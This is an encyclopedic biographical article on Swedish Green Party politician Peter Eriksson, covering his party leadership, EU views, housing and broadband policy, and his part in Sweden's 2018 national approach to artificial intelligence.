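# Peter Eriksson: Swedish Green Party leader, MEP and minister for digital development

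## Who is Peter Eriksson, and how did he reach the government?

Peter Eriksson (born 3 August 1958) is a Swedish politician who led the Green Party (Miljöpartiet de gröna) jointly with Maria Wetterstrand from 2002 to 2011. He later sat in the European Parliament and held two posts in the cabinet of Stefan Löfven, the Social Democratic prime minister. The Government Offices of Sweden, in *Peter Eriksson* (2022), date the first post to 2016–2019 and the second to 2019–2020. His main offices were:

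- member of Gällivare municipal council, from 1988
- member of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, 1994–1998 and 2002–2014
- head of Kalix municipality, 1999–2004
- spokesperson of the Green Party, 12 May 2002 – 21 May 2011
- chair of the Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution, 2010–2014
- member of the European Parliament, 1 July 2014 – 25 May 2016
- minister for housing and digital development, 25 May 2016 – 21 January 2019
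- minister for international development cooperation, 21 January 2019 – 17 December 2020

### The party he joined

Two spokespersons (språkrör), always one man and one woman, jointly lead the Green Party. The party dates from 1981 and grew out of the movement against nuclear power. It first won seats in the Riksdag in 1988, lost all of them in 1991 and came back in 1994.

Birger Schlaug, a party spokesperson both before and after the defeat of 1991, wrote in *Från koftor och sovsäck till kostymer och kristallkronor* (2001) that it served the party right. He recalled an unresolved quarrel between the Riksdag group and the committees that formed a sort of party leadership under the statutes. Nobody had responsibility, he wrote, and neither side took charge of the election campaign. Marianne Samuelsson, another former spokesperson, credited the party's gender quotas with rescuing it in 1994.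 In an interview for the party's anniversary book, Miljöpartiet's *Maskrosbarn* (2001), she said that no other Swedish party had quotas at the time, and that a female spokesperson could represent the party in the many debates on women's issues that year.

Eriksson joined the Green Party soon after it was founded. In an interview with Andrew van Leeuwen, he said he joined because of the environmental problems that came to light in the 1970s and the party's ideas about decentralising the political system, which he described as questions of democracy.

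### Gällivare, the Riksdag and Kalix

Eriksson went to school in Strängnäs, west of Stockholm, and has taught economics and social studies at upper-secondary level. He began his political career in 1988 on the council of Gällivare, in the far north of Sweden. In 1994, when the Greens returned to the Riksdag, he became one of their members there, his first full-time job in politics.

Accounts of 1998 differ slightly. Eriksson told van Leeuwen that he returned to the Riksdag that year, then resigned to become mayor of Kalix, which he calls his hometown. The biographical note printed with the interview lists him in office in Kalix from 1999 to 2004. Both can be right if he gave up his seat within months of the September 1998 election, which would also explain why lists of his Riksdag terms stop at 1998. "Mayor" is his own English word for the job. The Swedish foreign ministry used the formal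 title, chair of the municipal executive board (Utrikesdepartementet, 2020).

In Kalix, he put the party's support for local democracy into practice by holding referendums, including one on the municipal tax rate. He counts this among the most interesting things he did there. He argued that voters often do not know whether the municipality, the region or the state pays for a service, and that a vote on the tax rate gives them a reason to find out. He also argued that referendums on national questions would educate voters.

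In the 2002 election, the Greens won 4.6% of the vote nationally. Eriksson puts their share in Kalix at about 43%. By then he was also a spokesperson, and the election returned him to the Riksdag. For about two years he did all three jobs at once.

### Leading the Greens, 2002–2011

Eriksson and Wetterstrand took over in May 2002, four months before the September election. The party's share of the national vote then rose to 5.2% in 2006, not far above the 4% normally needed to enter the Riksdag, and to 7.3% in 2010. The 2010 result fell short of the party's 12% target and of the 10% or so it had reached in a run of polls, according to the English-language news site The Local.

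Eriksson told van Leeuwen that part of his job had been to make the Greens a more responsible party that others could accept in a government. The party had to overcome its early image. Ljunggren (2010), a political scientist, recalled that the first Green members of the Riksdag were asked what they would wear in the chamber. They won the right to wear a cardigan there, provided it had lapels. Ljunggren asked how these ridiculed "cousins from the country" had come within reach of government nearly thirty years after the party's founding.

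In his speech to the Green Party congress in Eskilstuna in February 2004, *Kongresstal 2004* (2004), Eriksson defended political visions but warned that they become dangerous and destructive if experience cannot change them. He praised nuance and laborious everyday political work. He also distanced the Greens from the Left Party, whose incoming leader had talked of nationalising banks and large companies, and remarked that such talk at least made the difference between the two parties obvious to everyone.

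Five years later he was arguing for governing with that same party. In his speech to the Skövde congress in May 2009, *Kongresstal 2009* (2009), Eriksson called the Greens a necessary part of a "red-green" alternative to Fredrik Reinfeldt's centre-right government. He added that they would probably have to grow for the combination to work. The red-green parties lost the 2010 election, and he never led the Greens into office.

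It is hard to say how much of the change was due to him and Wetterstrand. The Greens had already been supporting Social Democratic governments in the Riksdag since 1998, without ministers of their own, and continued until 2006. They entered a government only in 2014, three years after the pair had stepped down. Lagergren and Oskarson describe a subdued election night that year, as the party slipped from 7.3% to 6.9%. But cooperation with the Social Democrats mattered more than the party's size, and Löfven called in its new spokespersons, Åsa Romson and Gustav Fridolin, to form a coalition, as the two parties had promised during the campaign.

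The congress speeches also show what Eriksson wanted the party to stand for. In 2004 he attacked Göran Persson, then the Social Democratic prime minister, for wanting to restrict the free movement of workers from the countries about to join the EU. He said Sweden needed more people, and that its problem was jobs moving abroad. In 2009 he called for a "Green New Deal" of large public investments in renewable energy, energy-efficient buildings and fast trains. He argued that governments should save in a boom and spend in a slump, and that Reinfeldt's had done the reverse.

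He also wanted climate policy to limit the extraction of fossil fuels. He thought emissions trading had shown doubtful results, whereas an agreement on extraction could matter even if only a few countries signed it. His example was the Arctic, which he said might hold 20% of the world's fossil fuels. He dismissed the claim by Maud Olofsson, the deputy prime minister, that Sweden led the world in climate policy. He said Sweden compared well because earlier generations had built hydropower and district heating, and that a government should answer for its own decisions.

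### The demand to leave the EU

The Greens had campaigned against joining the EU in the 1994 referendum, and for years afterwards they wanted Sweden to leave. Eriksson shared that view when he became spokesperson, and he also opposed the euro. In *Tal på Miljöpartiets kongress 2003*, Eriksson (2003) compared the currency union to central heating for all of Europe with a single thermostat in Frankfurt. People in Norrbotten, his home county, would still be skiing when spring reached Paris, but their radiators would be set to the same heat. He likened a separate currency to insurance, which costs a little and protects against economic crises.

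Swedish voters rejected the euro in September 2003. Eriksson called the vote one of the most positive things he had ever experienced, because so many people had tried to learn about central banking and interest rates before deciding. He still thanked the no voters in 2009, during the financial crisis, and claimed without giving a source that Sweden would have lost another 100,000 jobs with the euro.

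In his 2004 congress speech, Eriksson said that a group in the party was, for the first time, arguing for a less critical line and had concluded that the EU was needed. He welcomed the debate, but still thought that criticism should dominate and that Sweden would be better off outside the union. He also reminded the congress that they were "a green party with EU criticism, not an EU-critical party with green spots". The party board had just decided to join the new European Green Party, along with 32 other parties. At the same congress, Wetterstrand (2004), in *Kongresstal 2004*, hoped that members would campaign together whether they thought Sweden could do most inside the union or outside it.

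The party kept its formal position for another four years. A Green motion in the Riksdag, *EU:s framtid* (Riksdagen, 2007), called for a new referendum on Swedish EU membership. According to the motion, the party had accepted the 1994 result but still opposed membership.

Wetterstrand then publicly changed sides. The Local reported that she had used six months of parental leave in Finland to test the arguments. She had come to think that the EU now had the tools to deal with environmental problems and was ready to use them. She also thought that, after enlargement to 27 countries, the union was no longer a club of the rich and was too large for excessive centralisation. She took her case to the party board and the members' newspaper, though she was far from sure that the party would follow.

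The Greens dropped the demand in October 2008 after an internal poll, as Grahnlaw (2009), a blog on EU affairs, recorded. Wetterstrand argued for the change publicly more than Eriksson did, though they led the party together at the time.

Members who wanted to keep the demand could cite Eriksson's own arguments from 2004 that centralisation was continuing, that plans for a common defence were moving ahead, and that the proposed constitution would place EU law even more firmly above Swedish law. The dispute was largely about whether enlargement would check these tendencies. Wetterstrand thought it would. Eriksson had partly shared this view in 2004, when he called enlargement the most positive thing about the EU and expected the new members to resist federalist plans, but wondered how much they would really change.

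The critics got part of what they wanted, because the party now accepted membership but still opposed transfers of power to Brussels. Later in 2008, Wetterstrand (2008) called the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU's institutions, a step in the wrong direction in the Green motion *med anledning av prop. 2007/08:168 Lissabonfördraget*. She argued that Sweden should halt ratification because Irish voters had rejected the treaty.

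Dropping the demand also removed an obstacle to joining a government, since the Social Democrats supported EU membership. Lars Ohly, the leader of the Left Party, made this point when he proposed that his own party drop it too. He said in The Local's *Time to accept EU membership* (2009) that the demand made it easier for others to sideline the Left Party, and that the party could not pursue it in practice anyway.

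### The Committee on the Constitution and the European Parliament

Eriksson chaired the Committee on the Constitution from 2010 to 2014, a post also listed in his official biography for the Nairobi Summit, *Peter Eriksson*. The committee prepares constitutional legislation and examines whether ministers have followed the rules in their work. The Greens were in opposition throughout those years, so he led the scrutiny of a government he had campaigned to replace. He also remained a party spokesperson until May 2011, when Fridolin and Romson succeeded him and Wetterstrand.

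In 2014 Eriksson won a seat in the European Parliament. He had spent much of his 2004 speech attacking the June List, a new party of euro opponents that wanted to use the European election to take power back from Brussels. He objected that only national parliaments could do that, and that going to the European Parliament to do it was as clever as flying to Africa to hunt moose. He argued that Greens could use the Parliament for the many practical matters it did decide on, such as the environment, consumer rights and research.

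In the European Parliament, Eriksson sat on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, whose remit includes telecommunications and information technology, so he had some contact with digital policy before it became his ministerial brief. He also belonged to the delegations for relations with Russia and Moldova and to the delegation to the Euronest Parliamentary Assembly, where members of the European Parliament meet parliamentarians from the EU's eastern neighbours. He was a vice-chair of the Greens–European Free Alliance group, which Rebecca Harms and Philippe Lamberts led at the time. Ska Keller, whom some biographies of Eriksson name as co-chair at that time, succeeded Harms in December 2016, after he had left.

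Eriksson left the European Parliament less than halfway through the term. Mehmet Kaplan, the Green housing minister, had resigned in April 2016, and on 25 May Löfven gave Eriksson the post, along with responsibility for digital development. Löfven called him one of the Greens' most experienced politicians, down-to-earth and focused on results and cooperation, the property magazine Fastighetstidningen reported in *Branschen nöjd med det otippade valet*. The magazine said the industry was pleased with the choice, which few had predicted. Lennart Weiss, commercial director of the construction company Veidekke, called him "the best Green we could get".

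## What did he do as minister for housing and digital development?

Eriksson's predecessor, Mehmet Kaplan, resigned after criticism of his contacts with Turkish nationalist organisations and his remarks about Israel. Per Bolund, another Green minister, looked after housing until Löfven's cabinet reshuffle in May 2016. Eriksson told Fastighetstidningen that his main task for the moment was to get a good result from the cross-party talks on housing policy. The talks broke down in June.

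### A divided digital portfolio

Kaplan had been minister for housing, urban development and IT, according to *Mehmet Kaplan presenterar vårbudgeten i Malmö* (2016), a press release from the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation (Näringsdepartementet). Löfven now split these duties. Karolina Skog, the new environment minister, took on urban development. Ardalan Shekarabi, the minister for public administration, took on e-government (public authorities' digital services). Eriksson got digital policy in general, including broadband, mobile networks and radio frequencies. Mikael Damberg, the minister for enterprise and innovation, already handled some of the digitisation of business.

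The technology industry had mixed feelings. TechSverige's *Congratulations Sweden*, written on the day of the reshuffle, welcomed the change from a "minister for IT" to a minister for digitalisation, which the trade association's members had long wanted. But the association complained that more ministers and ministries than before now shared responsibility for digital policy, although the industry wanted one person with a clear mandate. It also objected that Eriksson was responsible for housing as well, so neither field could get the priority it deserved. It asked who in the government would now push for digital technology in health care, schools and transport, which belonged neither to e-government nor to infrastructure.

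Combining the two briefs had an advantage that the second complaint left out, which was that Eriksson could work on digitising planning without needing another minister's help. Swedish municipalities drew up their maps and zoning plans in different digital formats, which made it hard for builders and authorities to exchange them. In February 2018 the government proposed a law allowing it to set common standards. According to the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation, Eriksson called this the most important change the government could make to shorten planning. He had also given the mapping agency and Boverket, the national housing agency, SEK 30 million between them for 2018 to digitise the planning and building process.

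The government separated housing from digital development when Eriksson left in January 2019. Bolund took housing again, and Anders Ygeman became minister for energy and digital development, so the industry still did not have a minister who worked only on digital policy.

### Broadband for the whole country

Eriksson presented the broadband strategy, *Sverige helt uppkopplat 2025* ("A completely connected Sweden by 2025"), shortly before Christmas 2016. The whole country was to have fast broadband by 2025, and 98% were to have access to at least 1 Gbit/s. By 2020, 95% of households and businesses were to have at least 100 Mbit/s. The EU's goal for 2025 was 100 Mbit/s for every household, on connections that operators could later upgrade to gigabit speed.

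The Swedish National Audit Office reviewed the government's broadband policy in June 2017. It found that Swedish households and businesses had some of the best access in the world, but it wanted better guidance for municipalities, changes to how the state distributed support, and a special assignment for the Competition Authority to examine the market. In its reply that November, the government said it had dealt with the first two points through assignments to the Post and Telecom Authority. It rejected the third, saying the Competition Authority could already look into problems in the market. Eriksson added that the auditors had partly been judging the previous government, whose target would have left a million people without fast broadband.

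Rural areas were the hardest to connect. By May 2018 the ministry acknowledged that obstacles threatened the 2020 target. The Post and Telecom Authority had told the government that the biggest obstacle was the Transport Administration, another state agency, and its principles for laying cables along rural roads. The government ordered the Transport Administration to prioritise broadband and work out how companies could lay fibre on the land beside state roads. Eriksson also wanted cheaper and better ways of burying fibre in gravel roads.

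On 1 March 2018, the government introduced a guarantee of 10 Mbit/s for homes and businesses without a basic internet connection. The applicant paid the first SEK 5,000 and the state covered costs above that, up to SEK 400,000. Eriksson said 10 Mbit/s was enough to watch public television online, run a business, deal with authorities and make video calls. Under the strategy, nearly everyone else was to have a connection 100 times as fast by 2025.

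In December 2018 the Post and Telecom Authority began to auction mobile licences in the 700 MHz band, which Eriksson called a foundation for 5G. Signals in this band carry far. One licence required the winner to spend between SEK 200 million and 300 million on mobile coverage in seven counties, mostly in the north. Eriksson had also appointed Sven-Erik Österberg, the governor of Stockholm County, to propose how Sweden should plan its use of radio frequencies from 2027 to 2047.

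Sweden rose from third to second place in the European Commission's digital index in May 2018. Eriksson credited broadband and the population's use of the internet, and said public services were the weak point, although these were largely Shekarabi's responsibility. In November 2021, under Ygeman, Sweden was third, and the government again cited good access to fast broadband. The index ranks countries against each other, so a high place is little evidence of whether Sweden was on course to reach 98%.

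### The 2017 digital strategy

The government presented its strategy for digital policy as a whole on 18 May 2017. The national approach to artificial intelligence, which complements it, followed a year later. The overall goal was for Sweden to become the world leader in using the opportunities of digital transformation. *Action on digital transformation* (2017), a press release from the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation, lists five sub-goals:

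- **Digital skills:** everyone in Sweden should be able to develop and use their digital skills.
- **Digital security:** Sweden should offer the best conditions for taking part in the digital society safely and for trusting it.
- **Digital innovation:** Sweden should offer the best conditions for developing, spreading and using digital innovations.
- **Digital leadership:** digital technology should make public and private organisations more efficient in relevant and legally sound ways.
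- **Digital infrastructure:** the whole country should have fast broadband and reliable mobile services.

Most of these goals had no numerical targets, so it would be hard to say when Sweden had reached them. Broadband was the exception, because it had its own strategy.

Eriksson compared the change to the industrial revolution and said that it needed clear political leadership. He conceded that jobs would disappear, but rejected a tax on robots because he thought it would only hold back innovation. He argued that if Sweden was at the forefront, it could influence how technology changed society, and a range of new jobs would appear. He did not estimate how many, or say whether people who lost their jobs would be able to do the new ones.

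To carry out the strategy, the government set up a digitalisation council, with an office at the Post and Telecom Authority, and a coordination group of state secretaries, the political appointees who rank just below ministers. In February 2018, Löfven and Eriksson agreed to fund a chief digital officer. They chose Åsa Zetterberg, who came from the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions (SKL) and had sat on the council. Her job was to help Eriksson coordinate work in other ministers' policy areas, which partly addressed the industry's first complaint.

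In July the government added a network of regional coordinators. It offered 21 regional bodies up to SEK 500,000 each for 2018 and SEK 1 million a year for the next two years, if the Riksdag approved the money. This would pay for roughly one official in each region.

Several smaller programmes dealt with skills. About 1.1 million Swedes seldom or never used the internet, and Eriksson had been impressed by a centre at the library in Motala where people could get help with digital services. The government gave the Swedish Internet Foundation SEK 9.6 million to open five to ten more such centres. The foundation added SEK 2.4 million and chose 15 municipalities, among them Gällivare, where Eriksson had begun his political career. Another programme, which he announced with Shekarabi, offered training to local politicians and senior officials. A third, at SEK 5 million a year, was for the managers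 and boards of small companies.

Eriksson had also ordered a review of Swedish digital policy from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, in March 2017. In its review, delivered in June 2018, the OECD concluded that Sweden was doing well and had high ambitions. But it said the country needed to connect more people, strengthen their skills, help the labour market adjust and put its digital strategy, published more than a year earlier, into action. The government had by then created several bodies to coordinate the work, but it did not set up the regional network until July.

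### Europe without Britain

On 23 March 2017, Eriksson set out his view of European digital policy in an article for the business newspaper Dagens Industri, *Utan digitalt ledarskap är Europa chanslöst* ("Without digital leadership, Europe has no chance").

Eriksson wrote that Sweden had the fastest broadband in the EU and the third-fastest in the world, according to the internet company Akamai, but that Swedish companies could gain from a larger market only if every member state took part. He also wrote that a working digital single market could add €415 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that Europe faced very hard competition from Asia and North America.

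Eriksson saw the Council of Ministers, where the member governments negotiate, as the obstacle. He thought the European Commission had understood the problem and the European Parliament, which he had left ten months earlier, often took a progressive line, but several governments were slowing things down. Britain had sided with Sweden on openness, competition, simpler rules and innovation, so its departure risked weakening that side in the Council. He concluded that Sweden should take more responsibility, build new alliances and lead the countries that wanted change.

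He was writing on his way into a ministerial meeting in Rome, part of the celebrations for the sixtieth anniversary of the Treaty of Rome. There he and his European colleagues were to launch two joint initiatives:

- a declaration of intent to keep working together across borders on connected and automated vehicles
- a European platform to support national programmes for the digitisation of industry, through which countries could share experience, invest together and look into common legal problems

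The article did not explain how a country of ten million people could make up for the loss of Britain's votes, or which governments Sweden should turn to. Its neighbours were part of the answer. In June 2017 the Nordic prime ministers created a temporary council of ministers for digitalisation, and Eriksson presented the programme for Sweden's coming chairmanship at the council's first meeting, in Oslo that December. The Nordic countries could agree on a common position, but they still needed the support of larger countries to win a vote in Brussels. Eriksson also went to Berlin in November to speak about digital leadership and European competitiveness, and to meet Deutsche Telekom.

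### Privacy and the 2018 election

In December 2017, before the EU's new data protection rules took effect, the government gave the Swedish Data Protection Authority another SEK 30 million a year. It also announced that the authority would do more to advise companies and public bodies, as well as supervise them. Eriksson said the changes would make it possible to develop new services while protecting privacy. The authority was also due to change its name to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, but did so only in 2021.

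In spring 2018 he worked on the risk of manipulation in that September's election. In one week in April he had meetings planned with Google in Sweden, two European commissioners in Brussels and Facebook at its European office in Dublin. On the Friday he and Morgan Johansson, the justice minister, were to meet internet companies and the Swedish newspaper publishers. The subjects were troll accounts, transparency in advertising, algorithms and illegal content such as threats. The ministry announced the meetings in advance and listed no promises from the companies, so the announcement indicates Eriksson's concerns more than his achievements.

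### Housing: subsidies and income requirements

The housing subsidy cost billions of kronor, while most of the digital measures cost tens of millions or less. The government announced the subsidy in 2015, when Kaplan was minister, and introduced it in autumn 2016 under Eriksson. Sweden had a large shortage of homes, which Eriksson attributed to a big generation of young adults and the arrival of many refugees in 2015–16. Boverket estimated in 2017 that the country would need 600,000 more homes by 2025.

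Eriksson told van Leeuwen that the subsidy was an exchange. The state paid part of the cost of building small and medium-sized rental flats, and the developer kept the rent below a set level. In the Stockholm region the basic support was at first SEK 6,600 per square metre, or SEK 198,000 for a flat of 30 square metres. The highest permitted standard rent was SEK 1,450 per square metre a year in the most expensive areas.

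In May 2018 the government raised support in Stockholm to SEK 7,100 and the maximum rent to SEK 1,550. Eriksson expected this to attract more developers, especially in the big cities, and to help people with less money. The two aims conflicted, since the higher rent limit also allowed landlords to charge more. Developers who added storeys to an existing building could now get a bonus of up to 75% of the basic support.

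By December 2018 the authorities had granted more than SEK 5.8 billion for over 20,000 homes, or about SEK 290,000 each. The homes equalled about 3% of Boverket's estimate. They were counted from approved applications, not finished buildings, and some might have been built even without state money.

The centre-right opposition considered the subsidy an ineffective use of public money. That same month, the Riksdag adopted a budget from the Moderates and the Christian Democrats that abolished it. Löfven's next government brought it back in a revised form in 2020, and another opposition budget closed it to new applications from 2022. Eriksson still counts the subsidy among his important achievements. He thinks the shortage is probably less widespread now, but he attributes this to lower immigration and fewer young people reaching adulthood.

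Eriksson also tried to get landlords to relax their income requirements, because new flats were of little use to people who could not meet them. Many landlords required an income of at least three times the rent, and Boverket estimated that about 14% of the population would fail that test. In June 2017, Eriksson and Johansson wrote an article in the newspaper Aftonbladet, *Fler ska ha möjlighet att efterfråga privata och allmännyttiga hyresrätter*, with the heads of the main organisations for private landlords and municipal housing companies. They announced a joint group to draw up a more flexible model for income requirements. They wrote that the requirements should match the landlord's actual risk and that landlords should count benefits as income.

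The four wanted to avoid regulation. They pointed to Stockholm's municipal housing companies, which now asked only that tenants have enough left to live on after paying the rent. According to the tenants' magazine Hem & Hyra, this had doubled the number of flats open to people on low incomes. But a voluntary model depended on landlords, who could usually choose among many applicants and had little reason to take a poorer one. The government had more leverage over landlords who took the building subsidy, because it could attach conditions to it. Eriksson said in July 2018 that the terms for getting a lease in the subsidised flats were much more generous than many landlords normally offered.

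## What did Sweden's 2018 approach to AI say, and what was his part in it?

Eriksson's 2017 digital strategy mentioned AI only five times in more than 40 pages, according to *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes* (Burden, Stenberg and colleagues, 2023). A year later the government had a separate document on AI, about a dozen pages long.

### Preparation

On 22 December 2017 the government asked Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, to study how Swedish industry and the public sector used AI, what more they could gain from it and what held them back. Vinnova had until 12 February to deliver an interim report and 30 April to finish. In its decision, Näringsdepartementet's *Uppdrag att genomföra en kartläggning och analys av AI* (2017), the government justified the study mainly on the grounds that AI could make Swedish industry more competitive. It also referred to a related assignment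 it had given Vinnova in March 2016, two months before Eriksson became a minister.

The agency Vinnova wrote in its final report, *Artificial Intelligence in Swedish Business and Society* (2018), that most assessments put potential economic growth twice as high with extensive use of AI as with little. But AI had so far made little practical difference in large parts of Swedish business and public services. Vinnova described a vicious circle in which managers who saw no clear benefit in AI did not recruit people who understood it, and without such people the benefit was hard to find. Lack of access to data was a crucial limit in most areas, and public bodies generally had weak incentives to change. Sweden was also relatively weak in AI research overall.

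Eriksson had argued in 2017 that new jobs would replace those lost to automation. Vinnova considered the net effect very uncertain, but saw no reason to assume that jobs would appear more slowly than they disappeared. It called knowledge of how AI might affect society, and of how to limit the harm, "highly undeveloped".

The National Innovation Council, which Löfven chaired, discussed AI on 19 March 2018. Åsa Zetterberg, the chief digital officer, took part. In an interview published for the meeting, she said that Sweden had to act quickly and address its skills shortage (Government Offices of Sweden, *Artificial intelligence will strengthen Sweden's welfare and competitiveness*, 2018). She also wanted to raise questions about ethics and transparency in developing algorithms.

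In April 2018, EU member states and Norway signed a declaration on cooperation in AI, and Sweden's own document followed in May. The government later summarised the declaration for the Riksdag in Regeringskansliet's *Samordnad plan för artificiell intelligens* (2019).

### The goal and the four areas

In the Swedish title of Regeringskansliet's *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens*, *inriktning* means "direction" or "orientation". People in Sweden have argued since its publication about whether the document was a strategy. Burden and colleagues call it a strategy because the government submitted it to the European Commission as one.

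The English version of the approach, the Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), sets a goal for Sweden to become a leader in using the opportunities of AI, in order to strengthen its welfare and competitiveness. It emphasises using the technology in health care, energy, transport, industry and public administration more than inventing it. The government took its general definition of AI, intelligence shown by machines, from Vinnova's interim report rather than the final one, which Vinnova published only that same month.

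The document has four areas, with 15 assessments of what the country needs.

The first area is education and training. The government expected the worldwide shortage of people with AI skills to get worse. It wanted universities to train enough of them, particularly through further education for people who already had a degree, where Vinnova saw a large short-term need. It also wanted non-technical programmes to include a strong AI component, because managers and other professionals would have to deal with the technology too. Finally, it wanted close links between research, teaching and innovation.

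The government wanted Sweden to do both basic and applied AI research, with good relations with the leading groups abroad and collaboration between universities, companies and public bodies. It also wanted civil and defence researchers to benefit from each other's work, for example on cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The only sum of money in the document is the SEK 1 billion that a private foundation, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, had announced in November 2017 that it would give to AI research.

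In the third area, innovation and use, the government wanted pilot projects and testbeds where companies and authorities could try out AI applications under real conditions. It thought the public sector had an almost unique volume of high-quality data to build on. Because Sweden was a small market, it also needed partners in other countries, above all in the EU. This area also included work to prevent and manage the risks of AI.

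The last area, framework and infrastructure, covers rules, data and computing power. The government said Sweden needed ethical principles, standards and regulations that would promote the use of AI and prevent harm. It also said the country should keep making public data available, keep its need for digital infrastructure under review and play an active part in EU policy. The government acknowledged that developers' demand for data could conflict with privacy, and wanted rules that balanced the two. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 25 May 2018, already provided some of those rules.

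Fourteen of the document's 15 assessments begin with "Sweden needs", and the other concerns universities. The document has no budget, no measurable targets and no deadlines for agencies. These omissions were probably deliberate, since its stated purpose was to give an overall direction and lay the foundation for later priorities. But they made it difficult to hold a minister responsible for the outcome.

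### Risks and safety

The government wrote that biased or manipulated data, lack of transparency, misuse and hostile use could lead to discrimination, loss of trust and financial damage, and affect how democracy works. It expected new kinds of intelligent cyber-attack, and thought AI might make it easier to attack democratic practices through disinformation. Errors in collecting or labelling data could also produce bad results without anyone intending them.

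The approach said that automating public agencies' decisions was particularly difficult because those decisions had to respect the rule of law. Algorithms therefore had to be transparent and comprehensible. Ethics, safety and security had to be part of early design rather than "an afterthought", especially in critical systems and those that affect the physical world, such as self-driving vehicles and medical applications. The document does not explain how a developer should meet this requirement or who would check.

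The government's own example shows how hard the principle was to apply. In *Färdriktning för artificiell intelligens beslutad*, Näringsdepartementet's press release on the document, the government praised Trelleborg, a southern municipality that used AI to process applications for income support. It said that staff had more time to help people find work, processing times had fallen, and more residents than ever had moved from benefits to jobs. The press release gives no evidence that AI caused the increase in people moving to jobs.

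The media researchers Kaun and Velkova describe the same system less favourably in *Sweden*, a survey of automated decisions. Trelleborg had cut its caseworkers from eleven to three and had not explicitly told applicants about the automation. When another municipality introduced the model, more than half of its caseworkers resigned in protest. Kaun and Velkova also considered the automated decisions illegal. A law that took effect in July 2018 allowed state agencies to automate decisions, but in municipalities an official had to approve any decision a computer suggested.

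The government did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI systems, though the subject had already been raised in the Riksdag. On 1 March 2018 Lotta Finstorp, a member for the Moderates, submitted a written question about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could in principle perform any task. Finstorp (2018), in *Artificiell generell intelligens*, cited the researchers Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. She wrote that leading researchers were unsure if or when such a machine would exist, but that its consequences could be catastrophic and the risks were too great to ignore. She asked whether the government would commission a university or institute to start work on ethical and safe AI. Her question went to Helene Hellmark Knutsson, the minister for research, not to Eriksson. The document published two months later includes a general demand for ethical and safe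 AI but does not mention general intelligence.

### The launch at Lindholmen

On 16 May 2018 Eriksson went to Lindholmen Science Park in Gothenburg to launch a collaboration between companies, universities, health care and the public sector. It was first called the AI Data Factory & Arena. The "factory" was to give researchers and companies access to large amounts of data and develop reliable ways of using it to train algorithms. The "arena" was where they could work together on applied projects, in fields from industrial products and finance to medicine, law and art.

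According to AI Sweden's *Sweden will create a leading international environment for collaboration on AI* (2018), Eriksson called the day Sweden presented its AI "mobilization plan" very exciting for the country and for Gothenburg. He said the plan would make Sweden and its companies considerably more competitive. He wanted universities, industry and the public sector to work together to make the country "a global leader in AI that attracts the brightest minds in the field".

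These remarks are about competitiveness and talent. Eriksson did not mention risks in them, although the announcement did in a single clause. By the "mobilization plan", he may have meant the collaboration itself or the national approach, which came out the same month. The announcement and the national approach are certainly related. The announcement opens with the claim that countries which use AI well and manage its risks will gain a competitive advantage, followed by one about a more efficient and relevant public sector. The national approach makes both claims in the same order and in very similar words.

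The collaboration grew into AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. Burden and colleagues put Vinnova's funding at about SEK 150 million for 2018–2024 and the number of partners at over 100. Some of the people they interviewed thought it brought the field together, while others found it too focused on certain regions and more interested in publicity than in substantial work.

### Was it Eriksson's document?

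Eriksson was minister for digital development when the government adopted the national approach, and the document complements the digital strategy he had presented. However, there is only weak evidence that the approach was his.

The document came from the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation, which Eriksson shared with Mikael Damberg, and has no minister's name on it. Damberg is the only minister quoted in the press release, where he says the government is pointing out the direction for the work Sweden must do together. The contact person was his press secretary. But six months earlier, Löfven and Eriksson had both signed the government's main communication to the Riksdag on digital policy, *Hur Sverige blir bäst i världen på att använda digitaliseringens möjligheter* (2017).

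The ministry's file numbers for the digital strategy and for Eriksson's Riksdag answers end in "D", while its number for the Vinnova assignment ends in "FÖF". If these endings stand for units of the ministry, the unit that ordered the study was not the one that handled his digital questions. That would fit the study's stated reason, the competitiveness of industry, which was Damberg's field.

Officials did much of the work. Burden and colleagues interviewed Johan Harvard, a deputy director at the ministry, and Patrick Eckemo, who held a senior position at the new Agency for Digital Government (DIGG) from 2018. They describe both men as drivers of the national policy from 2017 to 2019. Swedish governments take decisions collectively, so the whole cabinet was the formal author.

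Eriksson's other statements from the period are mostly about digital technology in general. His 2017 remarks on jobs and automation did not name AI. On 7 February 2018, five days before Vinnova's interim report was due, he answered two questions in the Riksdag. In *Uppföljning av digitaliseringsstrategin* (Eriksson 2018), he explained that the digitalisation council would propose indicators for each part of the digital strategy so that the government could measure progress. The other answer, *It-kompetens* (Näringsdepartementet 2018), listed programmes to improve digital skills in schools, libraries, small companies and the building sector. He did not mention AI in either answer, but the members had not asked about it, so the omission is weak evidence of how much the subject interested him.

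Eriksson can take credit for launching the collaboration in Gothenburg, and he shared political responsibility for the national approach as a member of the government and one of the ministry's ministers. The evidence does not establish that he wrote the approach or was the minister who led the work on it.

### What followed

Soon afterwards, in 2018, the government gave universities SEK 26 million from the Ministry of Education to build up AI skills and SEK 6 million for a platform with courses for professionals. The total was about 3% of the Wallenberg donation.

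In August 2018, while Eriksson was still in office, the government created the Committee for Technological Innovation and Ethics (KOMET). It was meant to identify laws that hindered new technology, reduce legal uncertainty, and speed up policy on matters such as precision medicine and automated vehicles. Jon Simonsson, a former head of the ministry's innovation section, led it.

On 2 May 2019, Anders Ygeman, Eriksson's successor in digital policy, announced three more assignments (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen kraftsamlar kring artificiell intelligens och öppna data*). DIGG was to help public bodies use AI and open up their data, and had to report on AI by the end of the year. The mapping agency was to identify geographical data that it could release, and an investigator was to propose how Sweden should carry out a new EU directive on public information. These decisions included named agencies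 and deadlines, which were missing in 2018.

The European Commission noted in its country report, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the Swedish document gave no financial provisions or estimates. Burden and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023 and found no explicit targets "beyond being best". They did not think this meant that the government considered AI unimportant. Its strategies for cancer care and the life sciences had also begun without dedicated funding, and ministers could later use such a document to justify spending on specific projects. The two Swedish researchers worked at RISE, a state-owned research institute that took part in Swedish AI policy, and they stated that they were not neutral.

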